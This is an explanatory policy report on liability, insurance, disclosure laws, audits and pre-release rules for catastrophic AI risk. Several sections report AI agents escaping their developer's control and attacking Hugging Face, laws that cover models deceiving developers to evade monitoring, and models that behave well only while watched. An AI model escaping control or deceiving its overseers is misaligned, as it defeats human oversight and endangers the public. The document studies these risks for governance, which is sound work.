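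Congress has promised to take whatever action is needed for "full and prompt compensation" of the public if damage exceeds the limit, according to *Senate Report 109-99*. The act does not say where the money would come from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the government as a third layer of insurance, but victims would get that money only if Congress later voted to provide it.

No accident has used up the private insurance. After Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They later settled a class action, and paid about $71 million in total for claims and litigation. The litigation ended in 2003. The act has worked well for an accident that insurance could cover, but the industry pool remains untested.

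Critics call the limit a subsidy because the industry does not pay the full cost of the worst accidents it might cause. The 2011 Fukushima disaster released radiation from three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. For a similar accident in the United States, the limit would be $47.8 billion, because the pool would pay for each reactor, leaving at least $42 billion in damage for Congress to consider. Supporters answer that the scheme gives victims a reliable source of money at little cost to taxpayers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the government has made a modest profit from it.

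That profit does not settle the argument, because decades of accounts may not include a rare disaster. Suppose one reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing $90 billion of damage. About $74 billion would be above the limit, so the subsidy would be worth about $740,000 a year, two-thirds of the roughly $1.1 million that a single-reactor site pays for private insurance. If the chance were one in a million, the subsidy would be worth only $74,000. Some of the $74 billion would go unpaid even without the act, because an owner worth $10 billion could pay less than the pool does.

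The nuclear liability pool is better at paying victims than at encouraging care. If an accident did $10 billion of damage, private insurance would pay the first $500 million and owners would owe $100 million for each of the 95 reactors, including the one that caused the accident. That reactor's owner would still lose it, which is a strong reason to be careful, but an AI developer might lose much less of its business after an accident.

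A pool of five AI developers would have to charge each one $3 billion to raise the same $15 billion. Private cover would also be more expensive. A nuclear site pays an annual premium of about 0.2% of its cover, while Trout estimated 6% to 10% for catastrophic AI risks. Weil objects to this approach for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

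### Making developers pay for one another

Friedman would make developers cover one another's liabilities, without capping what they owe. If one caused a catastrophe that it could not pay for, the others would have to pay the rest, as American insurance companies do when one of them fails. Riskier developers would pay a larger share.

Suppose five equally risky developers have $100 billion each and share liability for any harm that one of them can't cover. If one causes a $300 billion disaster, it pays $100 billion and each of the others pays $50 billion. In a $1 trillion disaster, all five lose everything and half the harm still goes uncompensated. Weil estimates that sharing liability raises the largest harm victims could collect for by less than a factor of ten.

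As with a mutual insurer, the larger benefit would be to give developers a reason to monitor one another. If one of the five runs a one-in-10,000 risk of a $1 trillion disaster, each of them expects to lose $10 million. Together they have reason to spend up to $50 million on preventing it, half of the $100 million of expected harm. They might agree on safety practices, or share tools that none of them would have enough reason to develop alone. Friedman thinks that competition law would probably allow genuine safety agreements, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. An exemption could also help the largest developers keep out newcomers.

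Sharing losses also creates moral hazard. Friedman's simplest solution is for the others to pay only when the responsible developer has nothing left, so that it still has its full $100 billion at stake. But if that developer goes bankrupt, its staff and technology could end up at less careful companies. He therefore considers letting the others pay sooner, perhaps as a loan that the responsible developer must repay.

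His way of measuring risk is weaker, because the formula he suggests uses computing power, model size and revenue, none of which shows how careful a developer is. Trout makes a similar criticism of Price-Anderson's old government fees, which depended on a plant's maximum power output, so operators paid no less for a safer plant of the same size. Under Friedman's formula, a developer could reduce its share by shrinking but not by testing its models more thoroughly, though it would still save its own $100 billion by avoiding a disaster.

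### When the government pays

Governments often pay when private money runs out. Trout argues that they cannot credibly promise to abandon victims or let an essential industry collapse, so they carry some of the risk even if no law requires it. Developers who expect a rescue have less to lose. Economists call this charity hazard.

Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could spend $6 million a year to remove a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a disaster that would bankrupt it. The precaution saves its owners an expected $10 million a year, so they pay for it. If they think there is an even chance that the government would rescue the company and their shares, the precaution saves them only $5 million a year, so they do not pay for it. A rescue that paid victims but left shareholders with nothing would avoid this effect.

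*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends an explicit government backstop for AI, with private insurers covering the first losses and the government covering losses above that. The government could demand security measures, openness or premiums in return, which it cannot easily do after a disaster. Without such conditions, the backstop would weaken developers' incentive to take care, just as expecting a rescue would. The American government already pays for damage caused by contractors who run Department of Energy nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion for an accident within the United States. In return, it can fine them for breaking safety rules, and employees and directors who knowingly and wilfully break those rules can face criminal penalties.

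Trout would instead charge for the backstop, with developers of models above a certain size paying a fee for every training run based on the risk of an uninsurable disaster. The fee for a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster would be $100 million, and a design that halved the risk would save the developer $50 million. Weil opposes taxing AI in advance because two models of the same size can differ greatly in danger, and nobody can yet measure the difference well. Trout proposes estimating the risk by surveying independent experts, insurers and developers.

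The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimate and predict how others will answer, and they earn more if their answer is more common than people predicted. In theory, honesty pays best if most other respondents are honest. Trout would make sure that most respondents had no financial interest in the answer, and might ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee. Experts can still be wrong when they answer honestly, and he accepts that the method needs more testing.

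The fees would also help pay for safety research. Under quadratic financing, the government adds more money to a project when more developers support it. The project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, and the government provides $12 million of that. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. This favours research that is useful to the whole industry, which a single developer would be slow to fund.

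### Harms that remain uncovered

Some catastrophic harms have no defendant a court could reach. In Weil's example, a company releases an open model and Chinese developers learn from it. Competition from them pushes an American rival to take less care, and the rival's system causes a disaster. Nobody could plausibly sue the first company. Liability also weakens if a government takes over AI development or if the responsible company is abroad, which is a problem for smaller harms too.

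Human extinction is the hardest case for liability because no one would be left to collect damages. Weil's punitive damages and Trout's fee would both avoid this problem by charging for the risk beforehand. If each of the 8 billion people now alive is valued at $10 million, their lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all is an expected loss of $80 billion. Weil imagines a company that could take that risk for a 50% chance of making $100 billion. Its owners' expected gain is $50 billion, so if they care only about money they will go ahead, although the expected harm to everyone is greater.

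An $80 billion charge would stop a company that could pay it. But a company worth $10 billion would go bankrupt whether it owed $80 billion for a one-in-a-million risk or $80 trillion for a one-in-a-thousand risk, so the charge would give it no reason to reduce the larger risk to the smaller one. Weil's rule would charge nothing for a model that behaved perfectly until it killed everyone, because no smaller accident would bring its developer to court. Trout's fee could still apply if the government had estimated the risk in advance. But the prospect of having to pay for the harm gives governments no extra reason to get that estimate right, because, as Trout points out, they could not pay for extinction either.

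## Disclosure and audits for the most capable models

Weil's punitive damages and Trout's fee both need an estimate of how dangerous a model is, and the developer holds most of the evidence. A disclosure duty can require the developer to share some of it. A warning helps only the users who read it, but a report to a regulator or the public can also protect people who never use the system. Legislators can use the report to write a safety standard, a victim's lawyer can use it to show what the company knew, and an insurer can use it to set a premium. Investors and employees can pressure a company whose record looks bad.

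### From information to care

Full insurance encourages care only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones, and reliable reports can help them do so. Suppose two developers each buy $10 billion of cover, and one has spent $30 million to cut its yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.2%. Without the reports, the insurer charges each about $60 million. With them, it charges the careful developer $20 million and the careless one $100 million, so the careless one has a reason to spend the $30 million too.

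The reports make the disaster less likely only because the insurer changes its prices. If neither developer had insurance or feared a lawsuit, the public would learn that one company was five times as dangerous as the other, and the more dangerous one might carry on as before. California's legislature accepted this limit when it passed its transparency law, SB 53, stating in its findings that safety would still depend partly on developers taking due care.

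John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A duty to publish test results goes out of date more slowly than a duty to run a particular test, but it lets the company decide how much testing to do.

There is some evidence from mining that publicity alone can change behaviour. A 2010 US law required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the government already published those records elsewhere. In a 2017 study, Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared these companies' mines with other owners' mines and found that the requirement reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, while labour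 productivity fell by about 0.9%.

That is a real gain, but a 13% reduction would only lower the hypothetical developer's risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe from ten times what it should be to 8.7 times. Mines also have enough accidents for investors to compare one year with the next, and government inspectors issue the citations. An AI developer writes its own reports and may have a clean record until its first disaster.

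### Vague promises and silence

State laws on the most capable models require large developers to publish a safety framework, and developers can face a penalty for not following it. A company that promises 200 hours of outside testing for each model can therefore be penalized for doing 150, while one that promises "appropriate" testing would be hard to penalize. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, points out that neither law explicitly requires any specific test, so the vaguer promise may be safer for the company.

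A company can also mislead with accurate statements. It might report that its model failed to design a dangerous virus in ten attempts without mentioning that the testers gave it only an hour each time. California forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are made reasonably and in good faith.

Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason not to report incidents. Suppose a developer discovers an incident, and reporting it would cost $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If the developer stays silent, there is a 50% chance that the incident comes out anyway, costing it the same $20 million plus a $1 million penalty. Silence costs $10.5 million on average, so the developer doesn't report. The penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make reporting cheaper. If customers and juries also punished the cover-up, so that being found out cost $40 million plus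 the $1 million penalty, silence would cost $20.5 million on average and reporting would be slightly cheaper.

### Whether records protect a careful developer

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that careful developers have less to fear from openness than they may think. American courts ask whether a company took reasonable precautions, and common practice does not settle the question. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner negligent because the boat lacked a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on managing AI risk is voluntary, but a court could still use it to judge what was reasonable. A developer with records showing that it followed the guidance would have a better defence.

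Suppose a careful developer faces a $50 million negligence claim. Without records, a jury can't see what precautions the developer took, and the developer has a 40% chance of losing. Keeping records would cost $5 million and cut that chance to 10%. Expected damages would fall from $20 million to $5 million, for a net saving of $10 million. For a careless developer, the same records might raise the chance of losing from 60% to 90%, so it would rather not keep them. This is a reason to make record-keeping compulsory.

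The argument works only where liability depends on fault. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not its records show that it took care. Even under negligence, a careful company's records can hurt it, because a memo about a danger that managers reasonably accepted may look terrible after an accident.

Kierans and colleagues rely on comparisons with other industries rather than data about lawsuits. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that good documentation can reduce a nuclear operator's liability and help it get insurance. They also cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance had allowed managers to overlook uncomfortable facts. Documentation is useful to a court or an insurer only if it records how the company dealt with its problems.

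### What the three state laws require

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, was the first state law to address catastrophic risks from AI, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to it in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026.

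All three laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but it is a crude substitute, because a company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing could fall outside the laws. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, includes the legislature's finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

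A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the change and explain why within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, it must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes.

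| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, with a $1,000 penalty for each day without it | Every year, with a $1,000 penalty for each day without it |
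| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in this law | Yes |
| Victims may sue over a violation | No | No | No |

Only the state attorney general can seek the main penalties. But the California and Illinois laws leave victims' other claims intact, so a victim could still sue for negligence and show the jury that the company had ignored its own published framework.

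A $1 million penalty is tiny for a company with $500 million in revenue. Protecting whistleblowers may do more to encourage reporting because it raises the chance that a company that stays silent will be exposed. In the earlier example, where reporting costs $20 million and the penalty is $1 million, the company would report only if the chance of exposure were above 95%. A $3 million penalty would lower that threshold only to 87%.

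### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

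The richest developers could pay far more than a billion dollars, and Anthropic's settlement with authors exceeded that amount. So for those companies, the laws cover many disasters that liability could still deter. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the laws' threshold of 51 deaths is equivalent to $510 million, about half their threshold for property damage.

Some much larger losses fall outside the definition. If a coding agent introduced an ordinary bug that shut down ten platforms at a cost of $6.2 billion, the loss would not count because the agent would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. Five thousand separate break-ins costing $1 million each would total $5 billion, but no single incident would come close to $1 billion.

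The duty to report incidents is even narrower. California requires a report if theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. It also requires one if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

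California's law may not have required any report of the Hugging Face break-in, in which 700 agents attacked the company. Nobody is known to have been hurt, though Hugging Face found that the agents had got into five customer datasets. Only the law's provision on deception could plausibly have applied, and OpenAI could have disputed that.

The deadlines run from the moment a developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. A company that monitors its agents badly therefore gets more time to report. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Fast reporting also helps only if someone passes on the warning. Suppose four other developers have the same weakness, and each has a 1% chance a day of a break-in costing $30 million. Warning them on day 3 instead of day 15 would prevent about $14 million of expected harm. The three laws let state agencies share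 reports with other government bodies, but none requires them to warn other developers.

### The first enforcement

The public can't yet tell how well companies are complying with SB 53. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first anonymised annual summary is not due before January 2027. New York's and Illinois's reporting duties begin that month.

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026, after Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and sent a subpoena on 30 September. OpenAI told his investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

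California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press).

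Bonta is suing under two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, and is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. At that rate, the state would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. But the older laws let him argue that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and put people in danger, whether or not anyone was hurt or the incident meets SB 53's definitions.

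### Audits

An auditor can look for what a company's own report leaves out. Illinois is the first state to require an audit for the most capable models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the governor signed it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the company, and can't accept a fee that depends on the findings. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days.

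The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law, including its own framework. A developer that promised one day of testing per model in its framework could pass by doing one day. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose a customer by reporting too many problems.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that letting companies hire their own auditors is a serious problem. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates when 59% did. In a 2013 study, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

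The Great American AI Act would give a federal agency some control over auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large developers would have to publish frameworks like those the state laws require. All developers of frontier models would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

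CAISI would also license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. Each large developer would have to hire at least one to audit it twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked. Auditors would send their reports to CAISI. They could refer violations to federal or state prosecutors, and would have to if a catastrophe seemed imminent. An auditor that was lenient with a developer might therefore lose its licence, though the developer would still be paying it.

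Federal auditors, unlike those in Illinois, would judge whether a developer's framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Whoever defines "acceptable" would in effect set a safety standard, so this part of the draft goes well beyond disclosure. It would also need expert staff. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, puts CAISI's proposed budget at $100 million a year, up from $15 million now.

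Such audits could easily be worth their cost. For the developer that could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, bringing its safety work up to the right level would save $67 million overall. Audits costing $10 million would pay for themselves if they had a 15% chance of achieving that.

The audit and transparency duties would expire after three years, and the draft would override some state laws for the same period. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours of its release, and the sponsors had not yet formally introduced it.

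## Catastrophic harm: rules that apply before release

The American state laws on the most capable models make large developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk, but a developer may still release a dangerous model if its own framework allows it. A rule that applies before release can prevent that release.

The economic case for acting before release begins with developers' inability to pay for a catastrophe afterwards. The harm from a rule that is too lax can also be harder to undo than the harm from one that is too strict. Society loses some benefits under an overly strict rule, but a government can relax it the next year, whereas nobody can reverse a pandemic or recall a model's published weights.

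Damage may also rise steeply past some threshold. Suppose a pathogen escapes and infects 1,000 people. If each case infects 0.9 others on average, about 10,000 people in total catch it before it dies out, but if each infects 1.1, the outbreak keeps growing until immunity or restrictions stop it. So a little extra help from an AI model in designing the pathogen could turn a local outbreak into a pandemic. AI agents that copy themselves to other computers might have a similar threshold, at the point where they spread faster than people can shut them down.

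### Prices and limits

Liability, insurance premiums and Trout's proposed fee all put a price on risk, while a safety standard fixes the amount of care. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when each approach works better. A regulator that knew every cost and benefit could get the same result either way, but the results differ when it is uncertain about firms' costs.

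Suppose a regulator measures safety work in units and thinks ten units is the right amount, because the tenth would cost a developer $10 million and prevent $10 million of expected harm. Each unit costs $1 million more than the one before. But the true cost is equally likely to be $2 million per unit higher or lower than the regulator thinks. The regulator can require ten units, or charge the developer a fee and cut it by $10 million for each unit of safety work. With the fee, the developer does eight units if the work proves expensive and twelve if it proves cheap.

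| How fast the value of further safety work falls | Result of the fee, compared with requiring ten units |
|---|---|
| By $250,000 per unit | $1.5 million better |
| By $4 million per unit | $6 million worse |

In the first row, eight units prevent nearly as much harm as ten, so it makes sense to let a developer with high costs save some money. In the second row, that developer saves $22 million by skipping two units that would have prevented $28 million of harm. Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of a price over a limit is

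σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs (4 in the example), C″ is how fast the cost of each further unit rises (1), and B″ is how fast its value changes (−0.25 or −4). A limit does better whenever the value of further units falls faster than their cost rises. Weitzman's extreme case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would be efficient, but if too few planes came, people would die.

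Regulators are probably less sure about the harm AI might do than about the cost of precautions. In Weitzman's formula, uncertainty about harm favours neither a fee nor a requirement, unless models that are more expensive to make safe are also more dangerous. If, in the first row, a unit of work that costs $2 million more than expected also prevents $1 million more harm, the fee does $500,000 worse than the requirement. This is because the fee lets the developer cut back when the work prevents the most harm.

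The number of firms also matters. A fee gets more of the work from firms that can do it cheaply, which is a large advantage when there are many firms with unrelated costs. In the second row of the table, a fee would be better than a requirement if more than four developers shared the same total amount of work and their costs were unrelated. If they all used similar methods and their costs rose and fell together, the requirement would still be better by $6 million. The few companies that build the most capable models fit this second case, while the thousands of firms that put AI to everyday use are closer to the first.

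Weitzman compares only a single price with a single limit, and liability is neither. A developer that could pay for any harm would have to consider the whole harm curve, however steep, and it would know its own costs better than a regulator does. But a developer can ignore any harm greater than it could pay for, and for a catastrophe that may include the part of the curve where harm rises steeply.

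### How fast to adopt a technology that might prove disastrous

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and sectors using it at that point may be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming. The best policy in the model is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage.

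Suppose a sector produces $100 billion a year with its old technology, which never improves. With AI, it would produce $120 billion a year, rising by 2% annually. Society thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will prove disastrous, in which case the disaster would come after five years on average. It would do $300 billion of damage a year at AI's present capability, and more as AI improves. There is a 50% chance that the sector couldn't switch back to the old technology. If society discounts the future at 5% a year, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that the sector should wait about five years before adopting AI, by which time the estimated chance of disaster has fallen to about 4%.

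If AI improves by 4% a year instead, the sector should wait about seven and a half years. Faster improvement makes AI more valuable, but it also makes the disaster worse, and when most of the gains lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them.

Without regulation, firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If a government can't set taxes that precisely, it can still do some good by prohibiting the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

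The main weakness of Acemoglu and Lensman's model is its assumption that society learns just as much about the risk if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024) assumes that people learn about harms through use, and finds that this can justify faster adoption if they can reverse it. Which model fits better depends on the harm. People can learn a lot about bad medical advice through use, but learning about engineered pandemics that way could be catastrophic. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume a single technology that society comes to trust over time. Several safe years with one AI model are weak evidence that a much more capable one is safe, so the estimated risk might not keep falling as it does in their model.

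### Testing, approval and disagreement about risk

The model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) has supported two different policies in different versions of the paper. In the first version, neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough by itself. If testing was cheap, combining testing with liability came close to the best outcome, even when developers could not pay for all the harm they caused.

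Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) put more weight on disagreement about expected harm. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion to its users. The regulator expects it to do $50 billion of harm to other people, but the developer sincerely expects only $5 billion. The developer would release the model even if it had to pay for all the harm. A tax based on the regulator's estimate could stop the release, but it couldn't make developers with different beliefs all run a safety trial of the right size. For that, the regulator would need to know what each developer believed, and developers would exaggerate their worries to pay less tax.

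Guerreiro and colleagues model a trial as a limited release to some users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the AI model is, but it may also do more harm. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of participants, a developer that rates the benefits of a trial relative to its costs 2.5 times as highly as the regulator does will want 6.25 times as many participants. Under the best policy, the regulator allows full release immediately if it is fairly sure that the AI model is safe. Otherwise it limits the size of the trial, then uses the results to approve the model or withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, and the policy still works if the developer couldn't pay for the harm. They cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to selected users in April 2026, as a voluntary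 trial of this kind.

This result depends on the regulator being right. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, so a regulator that overestimated the risks would block useful models and the outcome would still count as ideal. They also assume that the trial gives honest evidence and that its harm stays in proportion to the number of participants. A model that behaves well only while people are watching would violate the first assumption, and the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test, violated the second. If a release can't be reversed, the regulator makes a single decision, allowing the model only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms.

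Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works better when developers know much more than the regulator, both largely agree about the risk, and courts can collect damages. These conditions hold for many everyday harms but hardly any catastrophes.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) find that when a regulator doesn't know how firms learn, a limit on use that it adjusts as evidence arrives is a good choice. Gans (2025) finds that in a model without hidden disagreement about risk, taxes set in advance can achieve the best outcome. Lian and Schaab (2026) study how competition between countries affects their incentives to regulate. All of these results are theoretical. They show which assumptions favour which policy, but nobody has yet measured which assumptions hold.

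### What a regulator must know for each kind of rule

| Rule | What the regulator must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Which precautions work, and whether the developer has taken them | The developer meets the standard, but the danger lies elsewhere |
| Test before release | Which results are a sign of danger | The test misses the danger, or the model conceals it |
| Licence | Whether the developer is competent and its plans are adequate | The regulator favours companies it already knows |
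| Capability limit | Which measurable abilities are too dangerous | Useful and dangerous abilities come together |
| Waiting period | When the wait should start | Nobody uses the time to learn anything |
| Ban | How to recognise the banned system, and that no version of it is worth the risk | Society loses the benefits of systems that would have been safe |

A safety standard is easiest to enforce when an inspector can check whether the developer has taken a precaution. Weitzman notes that it is nearly impossible to measure how much pollution an open-pit mine leaks into the ground, but fairly easy to check which pollution controls the mine uses. Similarly, a regulator may be unable to measure the chance that thieves will steal a model's weights, but it can check whether the developer keeps them encrypted.

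Curl and Rozenshtein observe that rules are less precise the further they are from the final use. A cap on the computing power used for training would restrict a model for cancer research as well as one for designing weapons. A rule that a chatbot must refuse to help make pathogens is more precise, but it depends on the developer's safeguards working.

A test before release is useful only if someone can act on a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If an evaluation took one team 60 days, each team could finish about six a year. Five developers releasing six models each a year would then require five teams. With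 only two teams, 18 of the 30 models would come out without a full evaluation. The institute adds that, with only about five leading developers, government evaluations could be faster than building a new industry of private assessors.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A delay is worth imposing if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > B

where p₀ is the probability of catastrophe if the developer releases the model now, p₁ is the probability after the delay, L is the loss from a catastrophe and B is the benefit that society forgoes by waiting.

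Suppose a new model would be worth $40 billion to society over the year before a better one replaces it. A three-month delay then costs $10 billion. During the delay, testers can find and fix problems that account for half of the risk. The table shows how much expected harm the delay prevents for three sizes of disaster: $1 trillion, $16 trillion (the estimated cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States) and $80 quadrillion (human extinction).

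| Probability of catastrophe without the delay | $1 trillion loss | $16 trillion loss | $80 quadrillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $500,000 | $8 million | $40 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $800 million | $4 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | $8 billion | $40 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | $80 billion | $400 trillion |
| 1 in 20 | $25 billion | $400 billion | $2 quadrillion |
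| Probability at which a $10 billion delay breaks even | 1 in 50 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 4 million |

If the worst outcome is a $1 trillion disaster, two experts who put the risk at 1 in 100 and 1 in 20 will disagree about whether to wait. If the worst outcome is human extinction, anyone who puts the risk above 1 in 4 million should favor waiting. An argument for waiting that holds at such tiny probabilities is suspicious, because nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 4 million from one of 1 in 400 million.

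How much the delay reduces the probability of disaster deserves more attention than the probability itself. A delay during which nobody tests anything does not reduce the risk. If the delay removes a hundredth of the risk instead of half, the break-even probability for the $16 trillion disaster rises from 1 in 800 to 1 in 16. For a $1 trillion disaster, the delay would then break even only if the disaster were otherwise certain.

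If the test also wrongly blocks one safe model in ten, society loses the remaining $30 billion of that model's value, an average of about $3 billion per model tested. This raises the cost of the rule to $13 billion, so the rule breaks even when the chance of a $1 trillion disaster is about 1 in 38, up from 1 in 50.

A developer won't always delay a release voluntarily, even when it should. Suppose a model has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, and waiting three months would halve that risk. Waiting would prevent $25 billion of expected harm and cost society $10 billion. But a developer with $100 billion to lose would cut its own expected losses by only $2.5 billion and give up $3 billion in profit, so it releases the model.

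### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act already imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

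| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must also comply |

The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. The hypothetical developer that risked a $1 trillion catastrophe saved $23 million by doing too little safety work. A $1.5 billion fine would outweigh that saving if the developer had more than about a 1.5% chance of incurring it. The fine deters only if regulators can show that the developer broke the rule, and a duty to reduce systemic risks leaves plenty of room to argue about how much reduction is enough.

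The Act doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, although the Commission can later restrict the model or order its withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues think the EU's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under official supervision, resemble the trials in their model. The resemblance is loose, because companies choose whether to enter a sandbox. The Act's bans cover particular uses, such as some kinds of manipulation, and don't limit how capable a model may become.

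### Proposals in the United States

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that measures such as transparency laws were not enough. He wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

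In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. He thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

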